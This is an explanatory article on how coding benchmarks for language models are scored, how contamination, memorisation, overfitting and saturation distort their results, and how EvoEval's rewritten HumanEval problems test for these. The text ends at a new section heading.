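# Rewriting coding benchmarks with language models to test for memorisation and overfitting

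## Why a coding score may not measure coding skill

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model writes a program for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass a set of automated checks. Developers publish these scores in launch announcements, and companies use them to decide which tools to buy. But the best-known benchmarks have been on the public internet for years, along with their answers, and developers train language models on text from the public internet. A high score may therefore reflect programming skill, having seen the problems before, or both. One way to tell is to have a language model rewrite the problems and see whether the score drops.

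### What a score counts

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. One of the easiest has the parts found in nearly every coding problem: a statement, a reference solution and hidden tests. The statement gives the name of a function, `incr_list`, a description ("Return list with elements incremented by 1") and two examples, the first of which shows `[1, 2, 3]` becoming `[2, 3, 4]`. The reference solution is a program that the benchmark's makers supply and treat as correct. This problem can be solved in one line, such as `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, which the team's own model generated. The hidden tests call the submitted function on various inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They are hidden only in that the model's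 prompt leaves them out, and anyone can download them and the reference solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Chen and colleagues ran the code instead of comparing its text with the reference solution, because a correct program can differ from the reference in every line. The accuracy of the score therefore depends on the quality of the tests. EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that this lowered scores by as much as 28.9% and changed the ranking of the models.

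The wording of a problem also affects the score. A month after HumanEval, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 exercises written by crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python. Each has a description of about a sentence, a reference solution and three tests, which the model does see. Some descriptions were vague (one asked for the number of squares in a rectangle with no further detail), so the team edited part of the set by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79% with tidier statements, function signatures and tests. A similar change in score on rewritten problems may have the same cause.

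Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it they draw *n* attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the number *c* that pass, and average the following quantity over the problems:

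$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked from the *n* without replacement, all fail. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two of them pass. For *k* = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share of attempts that passed. For *k* = 2 there are ten ways to pick two attempts, three of which contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased. The score depends heavily on *k*. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of problems solved with one attempt each.

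### Contamination, memorisation, overfitting and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems, their solutions or close equivalents are in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this. Their training data included a large part of GitHub, which already held more than ten repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a contest site that had supplied part of an earlier benchmark. Writing new problems avoided contamination only until HumanEval itself was published on GitHub.

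Memorisation means that a model recalls a particular problem or solution instead of working the answer out. A model can be contaminated without memorising much, since it may meet a problem once among billions of documents and retain nothing useful. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a fairly clean case of recall. GPT-5.2 was given a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the suggestion that such a parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and a decision to implement it. The model recalled the project's history, not necessarily the benchmark, so the "close equivalents" of a problem can include release notes.

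Recall may add substantially to a coding score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to models' training data and those least similar to it. Recall may not explain all of the difference, because problems with many lookalikes online are probably also easier.

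A model can also overfit to a benchmark without having memorised any answers, doing better on its problems and style than on equally hard problems elsewhere. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on HumanEval with their scores on recent contest problems. They found one cluster of models that did well on both and another that did well only on HumanEval. The second cluster consisted mainly of open models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on selected examples. Jain and colleagues suggest that these models might be overfitting to HumanEval. Contest problems are harder, which would lower every model's score, but difficulty alone would not obviously produce a split that largely follows how the models were trained.

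A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. This can occur without contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. According to Kadam, the top score on it in September 2026 was 97.00% and the third-best model scored 96.20%, a difference of four tasks.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

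HumanEval problems take only a few lines of code to solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to be closer to what programmers do at work, and has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The model receives the issue and the project's code, 438,000 lines on average, and must produce a patch, a file of edits. The patch is checked with tests taken from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue. Each task has at least one test that failed before that change and passed after it, and a median of 51 further tests that check whether the rest of the software still works. The best-performing model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

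Contamination did not look serious at that point. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before 2023 with later ones, and most models did about equally well on both. Claude 2, when given the right files to edit, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. GPT-4 was the exception, but the team could afford to test it on only a quarter of the tasks. They took the result as promising. But with scores this low, there was little successful recall to detect.

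In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the SWE-bench coding benchmark. These remained after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three engineers reviewing each task. Developers came to report Verified scores routinely when they launched models. On February 23, 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same, for two reasons.

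One was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 interrogate three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 held the identifier, description, reference solution and tests of each task, and had fifteen turns in which to vary its prompts. Another model graded how much task-specific detail came back, and a further check guarded against GPT-5 having given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

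- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of the description of a Django task, produced the exact reference change, including a new condition that ends the login check early if the username or password is missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the programmer's comment there word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, returned details of its description and the patch, down to the line numbers.

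The Astropy case is weaker evidence of exposure to the task or its solution than it seems. The fix deleted the lines that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, so they were in Astropy's older source code, which a model can read during the test. The Gemini case is much harder to explain without such exposure. None of the three cases shows how many points a model gains from it, although OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible to solve.

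The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution does not need. For one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another one fails. In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests check all three bugs that the developers fixed in the same change. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

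These percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model had already struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and OpenAI judged them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI withdrew the benchmark was 80.9%. The September score of 97.00% means only 15 failures, so the leading system passed at least 67 of the faulty tasks. Good guessing may explain some of these passes, since an experienced programmer can often predict what a project would call a helper function. Guessing is unlikely to explain all 67, but knowledge of what the projects' developers went on to do would easily explain them.

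OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement until July, when an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Private problems and new problems

A benchmark's makers can limit exposure by keeping the problems private. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describes 100 tasks by practising engineers, of which 24 are public and 76 are held back. However, outsiders cannot inspect those 76 for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in its own benchmark. Companies' internal benchmarks are even less open to inspection. Ganhotra notes that the announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on an internal OpenAI benchmark but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's composition.

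Benchmark makers can also use problems newer than the model. LiveCodeBench, the source of the contest problems that Jain and colleagues compared with HumanEval, collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each one's date, so a tester can select those that appeared after a model's training data end. The dates also help detect contamination. A DeepSeek model scored far worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onward, the month it was released, and GPT-4o scored far worse on those from November 2023 onward, the month its training data end. Because the two models' scores fell at different dates, a general rise in the difficulty of LeetCode contests is an unlikely explanation.

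This protection lasts only while somebody keeps adding problems. The latest release of LiveCodeBench, version 6, holds 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, and Kadam points out that a model with a later training cutoff could have seen any of them. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, follows the common practice of testing on the later problems in version 6 to reduce overlap with training data, but the newest of these was already 17 months old. Other live benchmarks, such as SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, still add tasks.

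Testing a model on recent code does not guarantee that the code was absent from its training data. *BenchChecker* (2026) presents a statistical method for detecting whether a code repository was in a model's training data. The paper applies it to 580 repositories from the last three months of 2023, a period with minimal overlap with the reported training data of the three models tested. At the 5% significance level, the method flagged between 68 and 82 repositories per model, where chance would produce about 29 at most. The likely reason is that new repositories contain old code.

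### Rewriting the old problems

In rewriting, a language model, the generator, turns an existing benchmark problem, the seed problem, into a new one, for example by making it harder, changing its story or changing one requirement. Researchers don't need a team of engineers to write tasks from scratch, and they don't have to wait for the next contest. They can also directly compare one model's results on each seed problem and its rewritten version, which private and newly published problems don't allow. If the model had been recalling the seed's solution, its score should fall on the new problem. But its score can also fall because the new problem is harder or unclear, or because its reference solution is wrong.

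The idea has two precursors, neither designed to detect memorisation. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 rule-based transformations to the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP to test how easily a model could be made to fail. Some put typing errors or synonyms into the description, or translated it into German and back. Others renamed `find_char_long` as `findCharLong`, or replaced a `for` loop in partial code with an equivalent `while` loop. The transformations are meant to leave the task unchanged, so the original reference solution and tests still apply, and human annotators confirmed this for over 90% of the altered prompts. Even trivial changes could make the models of the time fail. For example, InCoder-6B correctly wrote a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, but after the description was translated into German and back, it wrote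 one that returns the opposite answer.

Wang and colleagues score the worst case. They make *s* altered versions of a prompt and give credit only if the model solves all of them, and they report the loss relative to the original score:

$$\text{Robust Drop}_s@k = \frac{\text{Pass@}k - \text{Robust Pass}_s@k}{\text{Pass@}k}$$

Requiring a model to solve all five versions of a problem heavily penalises ordinary unreliability. A model that solves each version with an independent probability of 0.8 solves all five only 33% of the time, a relative drop of 59% without any memorisation. A steady score would not rule out memorisation either, because a famous problem is still recognisable with a few typing errors.

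*WizardLM* (2023) introduced the generation method that benchmark rewriting later adopted. In this method, called Evol-Instruct, a language model rewrites instructions to make training data for other models. The process started with 52,000 instructions. In each round, ChatGPT received an instruction with one of six prompts, picked at random. Five of the prompts were for making the instruction more complicated, for example by adding a constraint or more steps of reasoning, and the sixth was for writing a new instruction in the same domain. The prompt for adding constraints allowed only 10 to 20 extra words, so that difficulty would increase gradually. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction, and a filter removed failures, such as a rewrite that added nothing or a short answer containing the word "sorry". Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions. The filter did not check whether the answers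 were correct. Training data can still be useful with some wrong answers, but whenever a benchmark's reference solution is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses marks.

*WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to programming. Its prompt asks for a slightly harder version of a programming question and suggests adding a constraint, replacing a common requirement with a rarer one, adding reasoning steps, including faulty code as a distraction, or tightening the limit on time or memory. The method expanded about 20,000 exercises into a training set of about 78,000. Fine-tuning the open model StarCoder on this set raised its score from 33.6% to 57.3% on HumanEval, but only from 43.6% to 51.8% on MBPP. The larger gain on HumanEval is consistent with overfitting but does not establish it. In 2024, EvoEval used this kind of prompt to turn HumanEval's own problems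 into a new test. Models trained on such exercises were already in circulation, so the rewritten problems may have been more familiar to them than intended.

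## Choosing what to change: the seven EvoEval rewrites

In March 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released EvoEval, a set of 828 problems that GPT-4 rewrote from HumanEval. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) describes seven kinds of rewrite, each with its own prompt, and the kind of rewrite largely determines what a fall in score can mean. Five kinds are solution-changing, meaning that the new problem needs a different program, and each has 100 problems. The other two are solution-preserving, so the original reference solution is still correct, and each covers all 164 HumanEval problems.

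### One seed problem, five new ones

HumanEval's `vowels_count` takes a word and returns the number of vowels in it. The vowels are a, e, i, o and u, plus y when it is the last letter, so "abcde" gives 2 and "ACEDY" gives 3. Artificial Analysis' *HumanEval Question 64*, a web page by a firm that tests models, prints the problem together with its reference solution. The solution treats capitals and small letters alike, and is equivalent to this line of Python:

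```python
return sum(c in "aeiouAEIOU" for c in s) + (s[-1] in "yY")
```

The *difficult* rewrite adds an optional second input to the function, a custom list of vowels. The prompt for this set asks for extra requirements or reasoning steps, much like the WizardCoder prompt. A solution recited from memory fails any test that supplies its own vowels. But a model that works out every answer will also score lower on harder problems, so a drop on this set is weak evidence of memorisation by itself. The drop is more informative when two models with the same HumanEval score fall by very different amounts.

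The *creative* rewrite moves much further from the seed. The prompt gives GPT-4 `vowels_count` only as an example of a coding problem and instructs it to avoid common programming concepts and write something fun to solve. It produced `create_alias`, which disguises a name by replacing each vowel with the next vowel in the cycle and each consonant with the next consonant in the alphabet, so "Bob" becomes "Cuc". A memorised answer to `vowels_count` is useless here, but comparing the two tasks is nearly useless too, because they have little in common beyond vowels. Invented tasks are also easy to leave incomplete. The statement of `create_alias`, as Xia and colleagues print it, does not say what replaces a z, so a model's solution may be marked wrong if it handles z differently from the reference solution.

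The *subtle* rewrite makes the function count only lowercase vowels and leaves everything else the same. The prompt suggests small changes such as adding a requirement, inverting one ("maximum" becomes "minimum"), replacing one with a similar one, or changing a constant. The correct answer for "ACEDY" is now 0, but a model that reproduces the seed's solution still returns 3. This is the most direct test of recall among the seven rewrites, and later researchers developed it into edits of a single step in the solution. The *subtle* rewrite works only if the hidden tests include capital letters, because the old and new programs both return 2 on "abcde".

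The change must also make the seed's solution wrong, and in at least one published problem it does not. The seed `below_zero` gives a list of deposits and withdrawals and asks whether an account that starts at zero ever falls below zero. GPT-4 changed both zeros to ones and called the result `below_one`. Raising the starting balance and the limit by the same amount doesn't change when the account crosses the limit, so the seed's solution still works and a model could pass by reciting it. When Xia and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this problem, it failed anyway, because it raised the limit to one but left the starting balance at zero. Neither example in the problem statement exposes the mistake, though the list `[3, -3]` would. GPT-4 may have kept the old starting balance because it had memorised the seed or because it misread the new problem.

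The *combine* rewrite merges two seeds. Here the second seed is `bf`, which takes two planets and returns those whose orbits lie between them, ordered by distance from the sun. The merged problem, `planet_vowel_count`, is to count the vowels in the names of the planets in between. For Mercury and Mars these are Venus and Earth, so the answer is 4. The problem statement still includes the phrase "sorted by the proximity to the sun", left over from `bf`, although order doesn't matter when the answer is a single number. The leftover is probably harmless, but a careful model could waste effort on it. A model can fail a combined problem because it cannot join the two tasks, because it gets one of them wrong, or because GPT-4 joined them badly.

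For the *tool-use* rewrite, GPT-4 writes a new problem and one or more working helper functions. In one example, the tested model receives the code of a helper called `check_vowel` and must write `frequency_count`, which returns how often each vowel occurs in a string. Using the helper is optional. The new task is usually harder than the seed, but the helper makes it easier, so the score can rise or fall.

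The two solution-preserving rewrites change only the description, leaving the function's name, inputs and correct program the same. The *verbose* version adds explanation and sometimes hints, while the *concise* version removes unnecessary detail, including examples that do not illustrate an unusual case. If the new wording is as clear as the old, a lower score suggests that the model had adapted to HumanEval's wording. But the added explanation does not always help. One seed problem asks how many *n*-digit numbers start or end with 1, and its verbose version spells out the 18 two-digit cases. GPT-4 answered with a formula that gives 20 for two digits.

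Xia and colleagues also compared the problem statements by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The creative and tool-use problems are far from the HumanEval originals, the difficult, subtle and combined ones are near, and the verbose and concise ones are almost identical. A model is more likely to recall the original problem when the rewrite is close to it, which helps test for memorisation if the old answer is now wrong.

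### From a draft to a finished problem

A rewritten problem needs a statement, a reference solution and tests that agree with one another, and GPT-4 wrote the first version of all of them. The procedure for the solution-changing sets runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a seed problem (or two) and one of the prompts, and writes a new problem.
2. GPT-4 writes a solution. It also supplies test inputs, taking them from the examples in the statement if there are any.
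3. A program runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs.
4. GPT-4 adds examples to the statement, or corrects those already there, to match the recorded outputs.
5. GPT-4 solves the repaired problem again.
6. A program runs the second solution on the same inputs. If its outputs differ from those of the first, GPT-4 rephrases the problem to remove the inconsistency, and the process repeats. If they agree, the statement, the solution and the tests move on together.
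7. Xia and colleagues read every problem and reference solution, correct the remaining faults, and use EvalPlus's method to generate more tests.

The comparison in step 6 assumes that a clear problem should lead the same model to the same answer twice. It can catch a contradictory problem statement, but is less likely to catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently. The second solution also depends on the first, because GPT-4 writes it after reading examples that the first solution produced. If the first solution misread the problem, the examples pass that misreading on to the second. When the two solutions disagree, the problem may be unclear, or it may be clear but too hard for GPT-4. In the second case, rephrasing could make the problem easier, which is one way a benchmark can come to favour the model that generated it.

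GPT-4 wrote the original solutions, yet it solved only 52% of the difficult problems in the final evaluation. This suggests that the automatic check missed many errors. Probably the human reviewers corrected many solutions, the added tests exposed errors that the first few inputs had not revealed, and GPT-4 often failed to repeat its earlier success.

Human review also missed some faults. In one difficult problem, the program must return the *n* longest strings that two lists share, sorted by increasing length. The first example gives the answer as "banana", "date", "elderberry", although "date" is shorter than "banana". Xia and colleagues present this problem as one that GPT-4 failed, and it did fail, because it mishandled ties between strings of equal length. But a program that correctly sorted the strings by increasing length would also contradict the example.

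The difficult, creative, combined and tool-use sets average between 43 and 52 tests per problem. For the subtle, verbose and concise sets, Xia and colleagues reused the EvalPlus inputs, more than 700 per problem. The output comparison allows a tolerance of one millionth for decimal numbers and uses special checks where several answers are correct. A submitted program can run for one second or four times as long as the reference solution takes, whichever is longer.

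### The scores of 51 models

Xia and colleagues measured the pass@1 scores of 51 models available at the time, with random sampling turned off. Every model's average score on the rewritten sets was lower than its HumanEval score. The table gives the average relative drop (the drop as a share of the HumanEval score) and the scores of the two models at the ends of the published range.

| Set | Average relative drop, 51 models | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
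|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | – | 82.3% | 28.0% |
| Difficult | 58.7% | 52.0% | 8.0% |
| Creative | 50.2% | 66.0% | 16.0% |
| Subtle | 5.0% | 76.0% | 25.0% |
| Combine | 78.1% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Tool use | 4.9% | 68.0% | 8.0% |
| Mean of the five rewritten sets | 39.4% | 63.0% | 12.0% |
| Mean of all six sets, HumanEval included | – | 66.2% | 14.7% |

The main result, a mean drop of 39.4%, averages very different experiments. The combined problems, which add the most work, produced the largest drop, and the subtle ones, which test recall most directly, produced one of the smallest. A benchmark maker could raise or lower the mean by choosing a different mix of rewrites.

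The figure for tool use is small because the new tasks were much harder than the seeds, but the helper functions made up for most of the added difficulty. When Xia and colleagues ran the same problems without the helpers, the average score was 28.6%, against roughly 54% for these models on HumanEval. Supplying the helpers raised scores by 81.3% on average.

The helpers raised the scores of instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned to carry out requests, by 60.4%, and those of base models, which only continue a text, by 122.0%. Part of this gap arises because the instruction-tuned models started higher. But a different starting point doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, whose instruction-tuned version beat its base version on HumanEval by 74.4% to 45.1% and lost to it on tool use by 51% to 55%. Xia and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mostly uses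 self-contained snippets, which give a model no practice in using existing functions. HumanEval problems are also self-contained, so the reversal could be due to overfitting to the benchmark's style, without any memorised answers.

The published range of drops, from 19.6% to 47.7%, has an arithmetical problem. The results table ends with an average for each model, and that average includes the HumanEval score itself. The range seems to come from this column. For GPT-4, 1 − 66.2/82.3 gives 19.6%, exactly the lower end. The original benchmark is then on both sides of the comparison, which makes every drop look smaller. If *H* is a model's HumanEval score and *A* its average on the five rewritten sets, the calculation is

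$$1-\frac{(H+5A)/6}{H}=\frac{5}{6}\left(1-\frac{A}{H}\right)$$

so each published drop is five-sixths of the real one. Without HumanEval in the average, GPT-4's drop is 23.5% and Mistral's is about 57%. The mean of 39.4% does not need correcting, since it comes from the five rewritten sets alone. But the abstract gives the mean and the range one after the other, as if they measured the same thing.

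The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4-Turbo came first on HumanEval, but GPT-4 beat it on the difficult, creative and combined sets. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus tied on HumanEval at 82.3%, but GPT-4 led by 13 points on creative problems and Claude 3 Opus led by 5 on subtle ones. With 100 problems in a set, a 5-point lead is only five problems and could be luck. The five leading models were within 10% of each other on HumanEval but more than 20% apart, on average, on the rewritten sets. Harder problems would spread out models near the top of the scale even if no model had seen a benchmark problem before. Some of the reordering is therefore evidence of saturation rather than overfitting.

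Further down the table, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a very small model, had similar HumanEval scores of 62.2% and 63.4%. But on the five rewritten sets, Gemini averaged 42.0% and the DeepSeek model 29.2%. Xia and colleagues regard gaps like this as a sign that the benchmark may have leaked into training data. Yet both models scored 53% on the subtle set, where repeating memorised answers should have hurt the DeepSeek model most. Its losses came on the longer and more complicated tasks. It may have been overfitted to short HumanEval-style exercises, or it may have been too small for anything harder.

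Training on rewritten exercises seems to have helped some models. WizardCoder-33B-V1.1 came tenth on HumanEval but fourth on both the difficult and the creative sets. Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2 was only three points behind it on HumanEval, but solved 22% of the difficult problems, while WizardCoder solved 48%. Xia and colleagues partly credit WizardCoder's training data. It is unclear from the scores whether the rewritten exercises taught WizardCoder to handle complicated requirements or merely made EvoEval's style familiar.

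### Comparing rewrites with their own seeds

The drop of 5.0% on the subtle set compares 100 rewritten problems with all 164 HumanEval problems. Xia and colleagues also compared the rewrites with the 100 seed problems they came from, and the average drop was 24.0%. The second drop is larger because the models did better on those 100 seeds than on HumanEval as a whole, which made the full benchmark too low a baseline.

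Suppose a model scores 60% on all of HumanEval, solves 75 of the 100 seeds, and solves 57 of the rewritten problems. Its score on the rewritten problems is 5% lower than on the whole benchmark (57/60 = 0.95) and 24% lower than on the seeds (57/75 = 0.76). Only the second comparison is matched, because the two groups of problems differ only in the rewriting. The two published averages imply that a typical model scored about a quarter higher on the seeds than on the full benchmark, as in this example.

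Xia and colleagues give no matched figure for the other four solution-changing sets. If those sets came from equally easy seeds, the average drop on difficult problems would be about 67% instead of 58.7%, and the drop on tool use would be about 24% instead of 4.9%.

A matched comparison also shows what happened to each pair of problems. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the model solves both the seed and the rewrite, *b* the number in which it solves only the seed, and *c* the number in which it solves only the rewrite. Then

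$$\text{matched drop}=\frac{(a+b)-(a+c)}{a+b}=\frac{b-c}{a+b}$$

The model above might have *a* = 50, *b* = 25 and *c* = 7. In seven cases it failed the seed but solved the rewrite, which recall of the seed's answer would hardly explain. These cases roughly indicate how often results change for ordinary reasons, such as a slightly easier requirement or luckier wording. If a report gives only the two totals, 75 and 57, readers can't tell how many such cases there were.

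Anyone can do this calculation for the models of 2024 without running them again. The EvoEval repository on GitHub has a "parent" field that identifies the HumanEval problem behind a rewrite, and EvoEval also released the programs that more than 50 models wrote for all seven sets and for HumanEval. A new benchmark should provide the parent field and the programs, because they take almost no effort to record during the work and are tedious to reconstruct afterwards.

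Even a matched drop of 24% on lightly edited problems does not establish memorisation. Matching controls for differences in seed difficulty, but some edits add a requirement, and others may have introduced errors.

### Longer and shorter wording

Xia and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored 3.4% lower on average on the verbose set than on HumanEval, and 4.0% lower on the concise set. Base models scored 0.5% higher on average on the verbose set and 2.1% higher on the concise set. Both sets reword all 164 HumanEval problems without changing the correct program, so the comparisons are matched. Xia and colleagues interpret the result as possible overfitting to HumanEval's exact descriptions, especially by instruction-tuned models.

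Two features of the result support this interpretation. The instruction-tuned models lost points both when GPT-4 added explanation and when it removed detail, so neither too much nor too little information readily explains the drop on its own. If GPT-4's versions had simply been worse than the originals, the base models should have lost points too.

But the effects are small. For a model that solves 115 of the 164 problems, a drop of 3.4% is about four problems. Base models also solve fewer problems, presumably the easiest, and clumsy rewording may be less likely to make a model fail a very easy problem than one it can barely solve. The prompts differ too, because a base model continues the code from the description, while an instruction-tuned model is asked to complete it. A fairer test would use only problems that both versions of a model can solve in the original wording.

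The subtle set showed a similar split. Instruction-tuned models lost 7.6% and base models less than 1%, which Xia and colleagues treat as a further sign of memorisation or contamination. These figures are weaker evidence because they again use all of HumanEval as the baseline, rather than the 100 easier seeds. A model that scores 82.3% on the full benchmark can score at most 100% on those seeds, about a fifth higher. A model that scores 28% could in principle score 46% on them, almost two-thirds higher, if all its successes were among them. Using the full benchmark therefore probably understates the losses of weaker models most, and most base models were weaker. Comparing each model's score on the subtle set with its score on the seeds might shrink the split between the groups, or even reverse it.

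### Joining problems and taking them apart

Testers can use the combined problems to check whether a model that solved both original problems can also solve their combination. GPT-4 had solved both original problems for 93 of the 100 combinations, and it solved 50 of those 93 combinations, or 53.8%. On the same measure, the other seven models in this analysis all scored below 50%. Xia and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to combine concepts they knew.

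A published failure by GPT-4 complicates this, because it shows that a model can combine two tasks correctly and still fail the combined problem. The problem joins a task that turns grade averages into letter grades with one that checks whether two strings use the same characters. GPT-4's program makes an error within each task. It gives a 3.0 average a B+, though the statement requires more than 3.0, and it compares how often each character occurs when it should only check which characters occur.

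GPT-4 may also have added new logic when it merged the seeds, so Xia and colleagues built a simpler set called Combine-naive. If problem A takes an input *x*, and problem B can take A's output, the new problem is to compute B(A(*x*)). They wrote two versions of each HumanEval problem by hand, one to come first in a combined description and one to come second. They then paired problems at random and kept the pairs in which A's output had the data type B needs, which gave 1,074 problems. One of them is to add two numbers, then return the product of the odd digits of the sum, or 0 if it has none. For 20 and 15, the sum is 35 and the answer is 15.

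This design is attractive to benchmark builders because the reference solution just applies one existing solution after the other, so no language model has to write it. It still needs some care, because matching types do not guarantee suitable values. For example, the digit problem expects a positive integer, but the sum of two integers can be negative.

GPT-4 solved 75.2% of the naive combinations whose parts it had solved separately. The table gives results for five of the eight models, along with results from a third experiment, Decompose. In Decompose, GPT-4 split each of 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller ones, and the testers counted how often a model solved both.

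| Model | Combine: solved, when both seeds solved | Combine-naive: solved, when both seeds solved | Decompose: both halves solved, when seed solved | Decompose: both halves solved, when seed failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 50 of 93 (53.8%) | 766 of 1,018 (75.2%) | 37 of 47 (78.7%) | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 38 of 79 (48.1%) | 407 of 863 (47.2%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) | 4 of 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 of 81 (43.2%) | 359 of 796 (45.1%) | 26 of 39 (66.7%) | 6 of 11 |
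| ChatGPT | 24 of 65 (36.9%) | 474 of 799 (59.3%) | 19 of 33 (57.6%) | 11 of 17 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 19 of 46 (41.3%) | 225 of 364 (61.8%) | 13 of 19 (68.4%) | 10 of 31 |

GPT-4 had a success rate of 75.2% on problems that combine two tasks it had already solved. Each task is slightly reworded, and the model must get both right. If it repeats each earlier success with a probability of 0.867, it gets both right 75.2% of the time, since 0.867² = 0.752. Ordinary slips in about one task out of seven would therefore be enough to produce the whole drop, without any special weakness in composition or any memorisation. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need to give the model each reworded part separately.

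The ranking on the naive set is also odd. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did worse than ChatGPT and Gemini, which they beat easily on HumanEval. A difference in how the models read or formatted this unusual kind of description is at least as plausible an explanation as the stronger models being so much worse at doing one thing after another. Gemini also solved 205 of the 535 naive combinations for which it had solved only one of the seeds, and 37 of the 175 for which it had solved neither. This is possible because problem B receives only problem A's output, so the inputs on which the model had failed B alone may never occur.

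The Decompose results look the most like memorisation. GPT-4 solved 47 of the 50 seeds, but for ten of those it failed one or both of the halves. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce solutions they have seen and be unable to apply the ideas to the smaller problems. Whether ChatGPT had solved a seed did not help predict whether it could solve the parts. It solved both halves for 19 of the 33 seeds it had solved and for 11 of the 17 it had failed, a slightly higher share.

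Recalled solutions would produce this pattern, but so would badly written halves. GPT-4 wrote the smaller problems, and splitting a short exercise in two may leave a piece that is trivial or unclear. The numbers are also very small, and a model has two chances to fail the halves but one to fail the seed. The experiment would be much more convincing with a second group of 50 problems, split in the same way, that no model could have seen.

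### EvoEval since 2024

No EvoEval scores for the leading models of 2026 appear to have been published. The most recent substantial results are in *EpiCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating training data for coding models. *EpiCoder* reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, scores 92.1% on HumanEval and averages 67.6% on the five solution-changing sets. GPT-4 averages 63.0% on the same sets, so Qwen's lead over GPT-4 falls from almost ten points on HumanEval to less than five.

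The Qwen model's lead over GPT-4 is uneven. It solved 90% of the subtle problems to GPT-4's 76%, but only 58% of the creative ones to GPT-4's 66%. Either better resistance to small changes or exposure to EvoEval would explain the first result. EvoEval's problems and reference solutions had been on GitHub for months before the Qwen model came out. Wang, Li and their co-authors include EvoEval among benchmarks chosen to be free of contamination. That description was reasonable in March 2024, but it becomes less so with every new model.

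Researchers have also moved on from EvoEval's seed problems, which come from HumanEval. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) lists HumanEval among the saturated benchmarks and adds harder problems to separate strong models. To test current models, *BenchEvolver* (2026) starts from LiveCodeBench instead. It compares the scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models on the original seeds and on its new problems.

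## Changing the story and keeping the solution

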